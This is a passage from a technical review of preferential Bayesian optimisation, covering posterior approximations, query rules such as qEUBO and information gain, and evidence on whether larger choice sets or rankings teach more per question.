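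*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares Laplace's method with the exact posterior, using the same seven comparisons of points on a one-dimensional function and the same prior and kernel settings for both. Laplace's method gave much worse estimates of the utility gaps. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports that skew Gaussian processes did better than Laplace's method and expectation propagation when a learner used its uncertainty to choose what to ask or to search for the best option. Both tests come from researchers who were developing the skew method, and their exact results don't carry over to softmax.

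### Accuracy and computing time

Siivola and colleagues compared variational inference and expectation propagation on choices of a single winner from a set. They plotted both posteriors for simple one-dimensional functions against a reference of 9,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws from six chains. After one choice among well-separated points, expectation propagation almost matched the reference. After a second choice, expectation propagation gave a posterior that was too wide, and variational inference gave one that was too narrow.

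Variational inference may not be the only cause of the narrow posterior. To avoid a difficult integral, Siivola and colleagues replaced the likelihood of each choice with a one-vs-each bound. This bound doesn't account for the noise that the winner's comparisons share, so it overstates the evidence. Their likelihood also used normal noise, so the test doesn't show how wide either posterior would be with the softmax likelihood. For small choice sets and alternatives with few features, they recommend expectation propagation or MCMC.

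Without a shortcut such as inducing points, fitting a Gaussian process to N questions with q new alternatives each takes time proportional to (Nq)³, whichever approximation the learner uses. Going from pairs to sets of four makes each fit take about eight times as long for the same number of questions. Rajagopalan and colleagues ask about 50 questions with four images each, which gives about 200 utilities to infer. Since 200³ is only 8 million, the cubic-time calculation takes a modern computer a fraction of a second. Laplace's method repeats such a calculation for every Newton step. Elliptical slice sampling needs it only once if the kernel is fixed, and each further draw takes time proportional to (Nq)².

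Laplace's method remains popular in recent work. Rajagopalan and colleagues use it with the softmax likelihood, and CUPID uses it with probit. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, so that people can see why the system ranks one option above another. It fits the utility of each leaf with Laplace's method, chosen for its computational simplicity, and leaves a comparison with other methods to future research. Erarslan and colleagues switched from Laplace's method to variational inference, which Benavoli and Azzimonti also use for Plackett-Luce rankings.

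Laplace's method is popular, but Benavoli and Azzimonti, citing a 2023 study by Takeno and colleagues, conclude that sampling is more accurate than any of the three Gaussian approximations for probit comparisons. The same probably holds for softmax posteriors, which are skewed in a similar way. When there are only a few dozen clicks, a Markov chain is fast enough to run at least occasionally to check a faster approximation.

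Sampling is much harder to justify for very large datasets. *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (2025) compared variational inference with MCMC on choices among ten alternatives, without a Gaussian process. With 500,000 observations, variational inference took 12 minutes and MCMC took almost 38 hours. Variational inference predicted new choices nearly as well, with 25.1% correct compared with 25.5% for MCMC, but it estimated the model less accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.131 compared with 0.071.

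A more accurate approximation can't correct a wrong likelihood. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons of home temperatures in which each temperature had a single random disturbance that affected all its comparisons. They then fitted a model that assumed new noise in every comparison, sampling from its exact posterior. The estimated utility function included the disturbances as if they were real features, and its error bars were too narrow.

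## Choosing which alternatives to show

Most people will answer only a few dozen questions, so a learner should select each choice set carefully. After every answer, it can use the updated posterior to score possible choice sets and show the highest-scoring one. The scoring formula is the *query rule*, which papers call an acquisition function.

The right rule depends on whether the learner has to estimate the whole utility function or only find its highest point. A robot that plans its own movements needs the whole function, but a program that helps someone find their favourite image doesn't have to work out whether a poor image ranks 80th or 90th.

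### Information gain about the whole utility function

The usual rule for learning the whole function measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If y is the answer to a question with choice set X, the *information gain* is

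gain(X) = H(f) − E_y[H(f | y)]

This is the entropy of the posterior now, minus its average entropy after the answer. Computing it directly would require a new posterior for every possible answer. Because information gain is symmetric, the learner can work with the entropy of the answer instead:

gain(X) = H(y) − E_f[H(y | f)]

The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the utilities were known, so it measures only the noise in the person's choices.

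In the earlier choice set of one landscape and three portraits, with landscape lovers and portrait lovers equally probable, the landscape has a 40% chance of being chosen and each portrait 20%, so the answer has an entropy of 1.92 bits. The entropy would be 1.36 bits for a known landscape lover and 1.90 for a known portrait lover, an average of 1.63, so the gain is about 0.30 bits. If the learner instead shows four portraits that both types like equally, the answer is even harder to predict, with an entropy of 2 bits. But all of that entropy is noise, so the gain is zero.

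Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compare this rule with *volume removal*, which was popular in robotics. Volume removal selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the largest share of the prior's weight. That share equals one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. It is 0.72 for the landscape question and 0.75 for the four portraits, so volume removal selects the useless question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same alternative q times is always among its best solutions. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because optimization programs usually stop at a different question that is only locally best. Even that question can be very hard to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to move, starting with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, would ask the person to choose between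 4.9 and 5.1.

With a Gaussian process, the kernel helps identify such questions. Suppose two images have the same estimated utility, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise on the gap between them is normal with variance 1. If the utilities are uncorrelated, a comparison gives about 0.41 bits. If the images are nearly identical and their utilities have a correlation of 0.95, it gives only about 0.04 bits, because the posterior already puts the gap close to zero. For a softmax choice among q alternatives, the learner draws many utility functions from the posterior, calculates the answer probabilities under each, and estimates both entropy terms from them.

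*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the two rules with simulated and real users. In the user studies, every participant got 15 questions from each rule. Information gain led to significantly faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially in the early questions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), which calls information gain BALD, found that it clearly beat random questions on three preference datasets.

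Picking the most informative question each time ignores later questions, but the loss is limited. If the possible questions form a finite set, Bıyık and colleagues' theorem implies that three times as many questions chosen this way give at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence. They also propose a stopping rule in which the designer gives each question a penalty in bits, for example for the time it takes to answer, and the learner stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

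### The expected utility of the best option

Information gain treats a bit about poor alternatives as equal to a bit about good ones. For finding a favourite, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed a different rule for pairs, which Astudillo and colleagues extended to larger choice sets:

qEUBO(X) = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q))]

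The name stands for the expected utility of the best option. The learner computes this expectation over the current posterior and shows the set for which it is highest. A set scores well if its members have high estimated utilities, and also if those utilities are uncertain in different ways, because then at least one of them is likely to be high.

Suppose the learner knows that image A has a utility of 1. It estimates image B's utility at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and image C's at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two estimates are independent. The qEUBO scores are 1.017 for A and B, 1.074 for B and C, and 1.198 for A and C. The rule therefore compares A, which has the highest expected utility, with C, which has the lowest expected utility but the most uncertainty.

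To see why this is a good question, suppose that the answers contain no noise and that the learner must recommend a single image after the next answer. It will recommend the image with the highest estimated utility. Let V(X) be the average utility of that recommendation if the learner asks about X. The best single next question maximises V(X), and rules based on V(X) are called *knowledge gradient* rules.

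If the learner asks about B and C, C wins with probability 0.38. C's estimated utility then rises to 1.47, and the learner recommends it. If B wins, B's estimate rises only to 0.82, so the learner recommends A, whose estimate is 1. V is therefore 0.38 × 1.47 + 0.62 × 1, or about 1.18. This is higher than the pair's qEUBO score because the learner can recommend A, which is not in the pair. But the two images it might recommend are A and C, and asking about those gives a higher V of 1.198.

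Astudillo and colleagues prove that this works in general, using two inequalities:

- qEUBO(X) is never higher than V(X). After a noise-free answer, the learner could recommend the winner, which would give the person the best member of X. The recommendation it actually makes is at least as good on average.
- V(X) is never higher than qEUBO(X⁺), where X⁺ contains the recommendation the learner would make after each possible answer. The person receives one member of X⁺, whose utility can't exceed that of its best member.

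The second inequality implies that no question has a V above the highest possible qEUBO score, and the first implies that the set with that score has a V at least that high. The set that maximises qEUBO is therefore the best single next question. Maximising qEUBO instead of V saves a lot of computation, because V requires a search over all alternatives for every possible answer, while qEUBO only requires the utilities of the alternatives in the set.

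### What noise costs

When people make mistakes, the equivalence no longer holds. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, with softmax noise, the V of the set chosen by qEUBO is at most

λ W((q − 1)/e)

below the best V achievable with noise-free answers. W is the Lambert function, which gives the number w for which w exp(w) equals its argument. The maximum loss is about 0.28λ for pairs and 0.60λ for sets of four.

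The bound comes from how much utility a person loses by sometimes picking the wrong alternative. In a pair with a utility gap g, the average loss is g times the probability of a mistake, or

g / (1 + exp(g/λ))

With two alternatives, the average loss from mistakes is the gap in utility times the probability of picking the worse one. That probability falls as the gap grows, and the average loss peaks at 0.28λ when the gap is about 1.28λ and the person picks the worse alternative 22% of the time. Larger sets offer more chances to pick a worse alternative, so the bound grows with q. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for pairs with probit noise.

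The guarantee's usefulness depends on how large λ is relative to what the learner can still gain. In the example, the best question raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 1 to 1.198. At λ = 0.1, noise reduces this gain by at most 0.028. At λ = 1, the possible loss of 0.28 is larger than the whole gain, so the guarantee does not ensure any improvement. The same happens late in any search, when the remaining improvements are small.

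### Sample average approximation

For a pair and a Gaussian posterior, qEUBO has an exact formula. For larger sets, the learner estimates the average from random draws and then has to find the set with the highest estimate. *Sample average approximation*, which Balandat, Karrer and colleagues (2019), in *BoTorch*, introduced to this kind of search, does this as follows:

1. The program draws many lists of q independent standard normal numbers and keeps them fixed.
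2. For a candidate set X, it uses the posterior mean and covariance to turn each list z into one possible set of utilities, m + Lz, as in variational inference.
3. It takes the highest utility in each draw and averages these maxima.
4. It calculates how the average would change if it changed the features of each alternative slightly.
5. It moves the features in the direction that raises the average and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the average stops rising.
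6. It repeats the climb from several starting sets and keeps the best result.

For A and C, four draws of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.3 give C the utilities −0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8. A's utility is always 1, so the maxima are 1, 1, 1 and 1.8, and their average is 1.2. The exact value is 1.198, though four draws would rarely come this close. Only the highest alternative in each draw affects the average, so raising C's estimated utility by 0.01 would raise the average by 0.0025, because C is highest in one draw out of four.

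If the program used new draws at every step, the score would fluctuate, and a lucky draw could look like an improvement. With fixed draws, the score is an ordinary function, so the program can use fast standard optimization methods. The set it finds is slightly tailored to those draws. Balandat and colleagues prove that this error disappears as the number of draws grows, provided that the kernel is smooth and the alternatives lie in a bounded region. Their theorem applies only to the best set under the fixed draws, and the search can still stop at a local maximum with a lower score.

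Gradient ascent also requires alternatives that can vary continuously, such as the settings of an image generator. A fixed collection of 1,000 images has about 41 billion possible sets of four, so the learner can score only a sample of them.

### Three other rules

*Expected improvement* is a standard rule for finding the maximum of a function whose values can be measured directly. Siivola and colleagues adapted it to choices. It takes the highest estimated utility among the alternatives shown so far, I, and maximises

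qEI(X) = E[max(0, max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q)) − I)]

If the best member of every set were certain to exceed I, this would equal qEUBO minus a constant, so both rules would choose the same set. Early in a search, I is low, so the two rules often choose similar sets. They choose different sets once the learner has a good favourite whose utility it has estimated precisely.

| Images shown | qEUBO | Expected improvement |
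|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.017 | 0.017 |
| A and C | 1.198 | 0.198 |
| B and C | 1.074 | 0.210 |

Expected improvement picks B and C. It leaves out A because A's utility is already known, so A can't improve on itself. Including A would waste a place if the learner could measure utilities directly, but the learner only observes choices. It can find out whether C is better than A only by comparing them or by linking them through other comparisons.

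Astudillo and colleagues prove that expected improvement can stop a search from making progress. In their example, two alternatives have known utilities of 0 and −1. Two challengers have utilities of 1 and ½ with probability 0.3, and −½ and −1 otherwise, in an unknown order. The learner recommends the alternative with a utility of 0, and expected improvement compares the two challengers with each other. The answer shows which challenger is better but not whether either is better than the recommended alternative. The learner therefore repeats the same comparison forever, and its recommendation falls short of the best alternative by 0.3 on average. qEUBO would compare a challenger with the recommended alternative, which would show whether the challengers are better.

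The same problem appeared in a simulation that started with many comparisons between a good solution and random alternatives. Expected improvement stalled, while qEUBO kept finding better solutions. Such starting data is common in practice, for example when a company wants to improve a product it already sells.

*Thompson sampling* draws q utility functions from the posterior and shows the best alternative under each. An alternative therefore appears about in proportion to its posterior probability of being the best. The method is simple and fast, but it picks each alternative separately, without accounting for what the person's choice among them would reveal. In Siivola and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as the expected improvement method.

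*Multinomial predictive entropy search* (MPES) measures information gain about which alternative is best, instead of about the whole utility function. Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, estimate this gain by listing 20 candidates for the best alternative and drawing 1,000 sets of utilities from the posterior. They group the draws by which candidate has the highest utility and average the softmax probabilities within each group. The gain is the entropy of the answer over all draws, minus its average entropy within the groups.

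Nguyen and colleagues found that MPES beat expected improvement and a form of Thompson sampling on all five of their pairwise test problems. But the Thompson method used the utility model with twice as many inputs, and their version of expected improvement chose the two alternatives separately, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the information-gain rule.

Information about which alternative is best also isn't always worth having. Suppose two images are equally likely to be the best, and the better one has a utility 0.01 higher than the other. A noise-free comparison would give one bit of information, but it would raise the expected utility of the recommendation by only 0.005.

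### How the rules compare on pairs

Astudillo and colleagues compared the rules on six problems with between four and seven features. Three were standard mathematical test functions (Ackley, Alpine1 and Hartmann). The others were a car design problem called Carcab, a search for the best sushi based on real people's preferences, and a search for the most realistic animation of fire. For the animation problem, they collected 100 human comparisons, fitted a model to them, and used that model as the true utility.

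Each run began with four random questions per feature, followed by 150 questions from the rule being tested. The sushi and animation problems had 100 runs each, and the other problems had 50 each. The score was the difference in utility between the best alternative and the one the learner would recommend.

With pairs of alternatives, qEUBO did best on every problem except Carcab. Expected improvement generally came second and Thompson sampling third. On Ackley, sushi and animation, which were tested at three noise levels, qEUBO's lead was largest when there was little noise, as the theory suggests.

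| Query rule | Average time to choose a question, across the six problems |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 5.9–8.9 seconds |
| Thompson sampling | 6.4–9.5 seconds |
| Expected improvement, adjusted for noise | 7.2–11.4 seconds |
| qEUBO | 7.2–12.4 seconds |
| MPES | 12.7–24.8 seconds |

A ten-second wait between clicks would annoy many people. Astudillo and colleagues suggest calculating the next question for each possible answer while the person is still looking at the current question.

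A program simulated all the answers in these tests, including those for the problems based on human data. It used the same softmax noise that the learner assumed, so the results don't show how well the rules work with decoys, near-duplicates or tired users. They are still good evidence that qEUBO uses answers efficiently when the softmax model is right.

Tests by Lin and colleagues give some evidence on whether matching the rule to the goal matters. They compared the pairwise version of qEUBO with information gain about the whole utility function in simulated design problems, such as making a car safer. The simulated person picked the worse option 10% of the time. When both rules searched the same set of achievable designs, qEUBO found designs at least as good as information gain did on every problem, but the differences were small.

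### What the convergence theorem covers

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from following qEUBO's recommendation falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. In the proof, each question reduces the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the ranking of the alternatives by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the current recommendation is wrong. Because the initial entropy is finite, the sum of these probabilities must also be finite.

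The theorem applies only to pairs from a finite set of alternatives. With softmax noise, it also requires the utility gap between any two alternatives to lie between two fixed positive numbers. A Gaussian-process prior violates this condition because it allows gaps of any size. The theorem covers such a prior if the person makes mistakes at the same rate however large the gap is, but then the likelihood isn't softmax. Astudillo and colleagues used a Gaussian process with softmax choices in their experiments, so that combination has no proof of convergence, even for pairs.

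### Newer rules

Theiner and colleagues (2026) describe the pairwise version of qEUBO as widely used. Its main weakness is that the formula contains no noise, so it doesn't penalise comparing two alternatives that the person can hardly tell apart.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, address this by calculating V exactly for pairs with probit noise. As explained in the last section, a probit choice means that a noisy utility gap is positive, which gives the new mean of any utility an exact formula. If x₁ beats x₂, the estimated utility of x becomes

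μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov(f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / √(v + n)

Here v is the variance of the utility gap, n is the variance of the noise on it, and τ is the estimated gap divided by √(v + n). φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The learner calculates the highest new mean after each of the two possible answers and weights each by the probability of that answer. The calculation is exact only for the next answer, since the posterior from earlier answers is a Gaussian approximation.

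Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six functions with two to seven features, using 100 questions and 20 repetitions. With little noise, it did better than qEUBO, expected improvement and random questions on all but one function. It also beat nearly all of them with more noise. A recent version of expected improvement was competitive with both other rules, which suggests stalling isn't inevitable in searches this long.

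On the Levy function with noise-free answers, qEUBO did slightly better than Wu and Gardner's rule, ending 0.0182 below the maximum compared with 0.0191. Its pairs had clustered near the estimated best point, while Wu and Gardner's rule chose pairs on either side of it. They explain that their rule was too cautious because it assumed noise that wasn't there. Their exact formula works only for pairs with probit noise, so it doesn't extend to a softmax choice among four images.

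Other recent work adapts information gain to particular kinds of question. In the study by Erarslan and colleagues, machine operators compared each sample with the previous one, so only the next sample had to be chosen. The method chooses it to learn as much as possible about the highest achievable utility, and the calculation includes "can't tell" as a possible answer. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes that each person belongs to one of several types with different priorities. Its rule combines a score for learning the person's type with a score for learning their exact priorities within that type.

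## Whether larger choice sets teach more per question

Several of the query rules above work for choice sets of any size, so someone still has to decide how many alternatives to show. One way to compare sizes is to ask how sharply an answer separates slightly different utilities. The curvature of the log-likelihood measures this, and statisticians call the curvature matrix the *information matrix*. For one pick at λ = 1, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its *trace*, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the information about the individual utilities. If all q alternatives have equal utility, every diagonal entry is (1/q)(1 − 1/q), so

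trace for one pick = 1 − 1/q

A full ranking of q alternatives is a series of picks from sets of q, q − 1 and so on down to 2, so its trace is the sum of the traces for those picks. For four alternatives, the total is 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.92.

A second measure is the number of possible answers. Choosing one of four alternatives has four possible answers, so it can convey at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ranking all four has 24 possible answers, so it can convey at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits.

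| Question | Trace | Trace per alternative shown | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per alternative shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Pick one of four | 0.75 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Pick one of ten | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Rank four | 1.92 | 0.48 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Rank ten | 7.07 | 0.71 | 21.8 | 2.18 |

Measured by the trace, one pick from four alternatives gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise answers, and one pick from a set of any size never gives more than two pairwise answers would. If the effort of answering a question depends on how many alternatives the person must look at, pairs are better than larger sets for single picks, but rankings are better than both.

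The trace applies when the alternatives are nearly tied, so that noise decides most of the answers. The maximum number of bits applies when the answers contain no noise and the learner can't predict them at all. Real questions usually fall between these cases, and the advantage of larger sets depends on where. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes is looking for the best of 100 images, and each question includes the previous winner. Pairwise questions eliminate one image at a time, so the search takes 99 questions. Questions with four images eliminate three at a time, so the search takes 33. Each pick among four then replaces three pairwise answers, which is more than either measure suggests, because the pairwise answers become predictable as the search goes on. An image that has already beaten 50 others will probably beat the next one too.

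Like information gain, both measures treat good and poor alternatives alike. They ignore the person's time and what the learner already knows from similar alternatives, and they assume that people choose equally well from sets of any size.

### Theory for picks and for rankings

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studied how many questions a learner needs to rank n items when answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. The learner can use earlier answers to select the next set. The softmax weights are scaled so that the best item has weight 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final ranking must order every pair of items correctly, except pairs whose weights differ by less than ε.

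If the person names only the winner of each set, the required number of questions is of the order of

(n/ε²) ln(n/δ)

The set size doesn't appear in this formula. Saha and Gopalan also prove that no method can improve on this order of growth. If the person instead ranks the top m items, the number of questions falls by a factor of m.

The result for single winners may seem to contradict the trace, which gives picks from larger sets a modest advantage. But a statement about order ignores constant factors, and one of the paper's own methods shows the size of the factor. The method selects one item as a pivot, divides the others into groups of q − 1, and adds the pivot to each group. Larger sets mean fewer groups. But in a set of nearly tied items, the pivot or a particular rival wins only about 2/q of the time, and only those answers compare the two. The method therefore asks about each group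 a number of times proportional to q, and the total number of questions is proportional to

q(n − 1)/(q − 1)

For 100 items, this is 198 questions for pairs, 132 for sets of four and 110 for sets of ten, not counting those needed to find the pivot. Sets of four reduce the number of questions by a factor of 1.5 and sets of ten by a factor of 1.8, exactly the factors calculated from the trace. The theorem doesn't include this gain because it is never more than a factor of two.

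The factor of m also fits the calculation. Each further place in a ranking is another softmax choice, which adds nearly 1 to the trace while many alternatives remain. Ranking the top three of ten gives a trace of 2.66, almost three times the trace from naming only the winner.

Researchers often discard this extra information. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), many academic studies on training language models use a reward model to score several responses, then keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

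Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that full rankings of larger sets help with a different goal. In each round, the learner receives a randomly drawn prompt, shows up to q responses to it, and gets a Plackett-Luce ranking of all of them. The reward is linear in d known features. After T rounds, the learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt, and its loss is the average amount of reward it misses by not picking the best one. If every set has q responses, the main term in the bound on this loss is, apart from constants and logarithms,

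d/√(qT)

Sets of four would need half as many questions as pairs for the same guarantee, and sets of ten would need a fifth as many. A full ranking is the case m = q in Saha and Gopalan's theorem, so the two papers agree on how rankings scale with set size. Lee and colleagues did not study single picks, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that single picks give no faster rate.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of d/(q√T). This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √q, so for sets of four it does not rule out a further halving of the loss. The trace of a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to q, which suggests that the upper bound is closer to the best achievable loss.

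The guarantee applies only in the very long run, because it includes a second term that shrinks faster than the main one as T grows but is very large at first. With five features, sets of four and rewards between −1 and 1, the second term is larger for about the first trillion questions if the learner uses the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and for about the first 16 million if it splits the rankings into pairs. These figures ignore the hidden constants and logarithms. The experiments are better evidence for anyone who can ask 50 questions.

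Lee and colleagues favour splitting rankings into pairs partly because the second term is smaller. Splitting also means that selecting the next set takes less computation, because the learner doesn't have to average over possible rankings. In simulations with five features, 100 possible responses and sets of five, the average loss after 200 questions was 0.02 with split pairs and 0.04 with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in approximating the averages over rankings. This result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the full likelihood gives lower variance on the same data, because the two learners in the simulations also asked different questions.

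The loss in these simulations fell as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 10. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with real text, using 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, 20,000 questions and sets of up to seven responses. However, a reward model supplied both the rankings and the true rewards, so the test involved no tired or careless readers. A person ranking seven texts would also have to read 3.5 times as many as one comparing two.

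### Counting questions or counting alternatives

Two sets of experiments on finding a favourite alternative seem to give conflicting results on larger choice sets. Siivola and colleagues found no clear difference between sets of two to six alternatives. Astudillo and colleagues found that sets of four needed fewer questions than pairs, and they contrast this with the earlier result. The two sets of experiments differed in several ways.

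| | Siivola and colleagues | Astudillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Set sizes | 2 to 6 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| Features per alternative | Up to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Progress plotted against | Alternatives shown | Questions asked |
| Score | Best alternative shown so far | Alternative the learner would recommend |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 50 or 100 |
| Main query rules | Expected improvement, Thompson sampling | qEUBO and the main existing rules |

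Most of the disagreement arises because Siivola and colleagues counted the alternatives shown, while Astudillo and colleagues counted questions. After showing 60 alternatives, a learner has received 30 answers if it uses pairs but only 10 if it uses sets of six. If both methods have found equally good alternatives by then, sets of six needed a third as many questions. Siivola and colleagues' plots show no difference between set sizes, which therefore implies a considerable gain per question from larger sets. After 150 questions, a learner has shown 300 alternatives in pairs or 600 in sets of four, so the advantage that Astudillo and colleagues found doesn't establish that a learner gains more per alternative from larger sets.

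The learners also started with different amounts of data. For a problem with six features, each run began with 24 random questions, which included 48 alternatives if asked as pairs and 96 if asked as sets of four. The comparison is fair if only the number of questions matters, but part of the gain from larger sets came from random exploration.

The results also depend on how Siivola and colleagues scored the learner, which got credit as soon as a good alternative appeared in a set, even if it failed to recognise how good that alternative was. With few features, showing enough alternatives will often produce a good one by luck, and the chance of this depends on how many are shown, not on how they are grouped. They also set the kernel in advance from 2,500 exact values of the function, so the learner needed fewer answers to work out how smoothly utility varied. On datasets of real food preferences,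 every method barely beat random search because the features explained too little, so those tests were unlikely to reveal an effect of set size.

In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, all the query rules benefited from sets of four, but qEUBO seemed to benefit most. The further gain from four to six was smaller and less consistent. This fits the calculations above, in which going from two to four raises the trace by 50%, but going from four to six raises it by only 11%. Even in a search without mistakes, the first step triples the number of alternatives eliminated per question, while the second increases it by two-thirds.

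Siivola and colleagues also compared single winners with full rankings. For sets of four, averaged over six test functions, switching from winners to rankings helped less than changing the query rule. Measured by the trace, a ranking of four contains 2.6 times as much information as a pick, but much of the extra information is about the order of the losers, which helps little in finding the best alternative. Lee and colleagues' learner had to estimate rewards that apply across many prompts, so the order of the losers on one prompt could help it choose well on another.

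Both experiments simulated answers with the same noise for sets of two and six alternatives, so neither could show whether people choose less carefully from larger sets.

### People choosing among up to ten images

Rajagopalan and colleagues tested MultiBO, their system for reproducing a target image, with a human choosing from sets of different sizes. They measured how far the final image was from the target with LPIPS, a score based on how neural networks represent images. Lower scores are better.

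| Images per question | Images shown in 50 rounds | Final distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.64 |

Sets of four clearly did better than pairs for the same number of questions. Similarity, measured separately with the CLIP image model, also rose from 0.81 with pairs to 0.94 with larger sets. As in the simulations, going from four to six helped little. Sets of ten did almost as badly as pairs, even though people saw five times as many images.

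The difference between four and six images is too small to interpret. In another test, the researchers replaced the person with a program that had access to the target and chose by LPIPS, the same measure used for scoring. Its final distance was 0.59, worse than the 0.55 people achieved. The researchers see this as evidence that people notice things LPIPS doesn't capture. The result also suggests that a difference of 0.01 means very little.

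Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute the poor result for ten images to too much choice, which they say makes people's preferences less reliable. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how long people took to choose or how often they contradicted themselves. The study's 30 volunteers only judged final images, so their ratings don't test this explanation.

The way MultiBO selects images may also have contributed. It places them between its current best guess and a promising new candidate, with some random variation. If the images were evenly spaced along that line, neighbours in a set of ten would be only a third as far apart as neighbours in a set of four. People may therefore have struggled because the images were so similar rather than because there were ten of them. Similar images also make failures of IIA more likely. The researchers report that progress can stall when people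 must choose between equally good or equally bad images.

MultiBO also lets people select several images when they can't name a single best one, so its advantage over pairs may come partly from this flexibility. A test that better controls for people's effort would use 100 rounds of two images and 50 rounds of four, so that everyone sees 200 images.

### Rankings from a model that doesn't tire

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, in place of a person. Luna ranked randomly selected pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. A reward model was trained on these rankings and then used to train the arm. For each set size, Luna answered four questions in each of 182 rounds, 728 in total. The table gives the trained arm's success rate, averaged over five runs.

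| Training data and method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
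| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The standard errors of the learned methods range from 3 to 22 percentage points, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The largest gap between Plackett-Luce and split pairs was on the button task with rankings of five, 26% against 7%. This gap has a p-value of 0.045 on its own, but 0.405 after correction for the study's nine such comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that keeping the whole ranking may help with larger sets, but their data are not enough to establish this.

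The lack of a clear advantage over pairs is more surprising. When utilities are equal, a ranking of five contains as much information as about 5.4 pairwise answers, and Lee and colleagues found steady gains from longer rankings. But on the drawer task, rewards learned from pairs already did as well as the true reward, so more information could hardly help. On the other two tasks, every learned reward fell far short of the true one. The main problem there may have been poor judgments by the model, since the researchers report that the models they tried were sensitive to the camera view and struggled with complex scenes, and collecting more judgments of the same kind doesn't correct systematic mistakes. The questions were also random, whereas Lee and colleagues' learner selected sets to reduce its uncertainty.

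Katkuri and colleagues also tried asking for one ranking of three pictures per round on the drawer task. The average success rate was 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with split pairs, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. Pairwise questions had reached 89% with four per round. A ranking of three is worth about 2.3 pairwise answers at equal utilities, so we would not expect one ranking to replace four comparisons. But with five runs, the difference between 49% and 89% wasn't statistically significant.

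### Time and mistakes

Whether to count questions or alternatives depends on what takes up the person's time. Suppose each question has a fixed cost of c seconds, for example to read the prompt or wait for the next images, and each alternative takes r seconds to look at. For a single pick between nearly tied alternatives, the information per second is then

(1 − 1/q) / (c + qr)

This is highest when

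q = 1 + √(1 + c/r)

If a question takes no time beyond looking at the alternatives, pairs are best. Sets of four are best if the fixed time per question is eight times the time it takes to look at one alternative, and sets of ten only if it is 80 times as long. If a program takes ten seconds to choose the next images and a person needs one second to look at each, the ideal set size is about 4.3.

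This supports the reasoning of Ziegler and colleagues, who used four-way choices because labelers had to read the prompt anyway. By the same formula, though, four options beat two only if reading the prompt takes more than twice as long as reading one option. In a search without mistakes, larger sets have a bigger advantage. Siivola and colleagues describe a case where each question has a high fixed overhead for another reason. A food company can make only a small batch of products at a time, and people usually have to taste them while they are fresh. Testing the whole batch together then makes sense even if the tasting takes longer.

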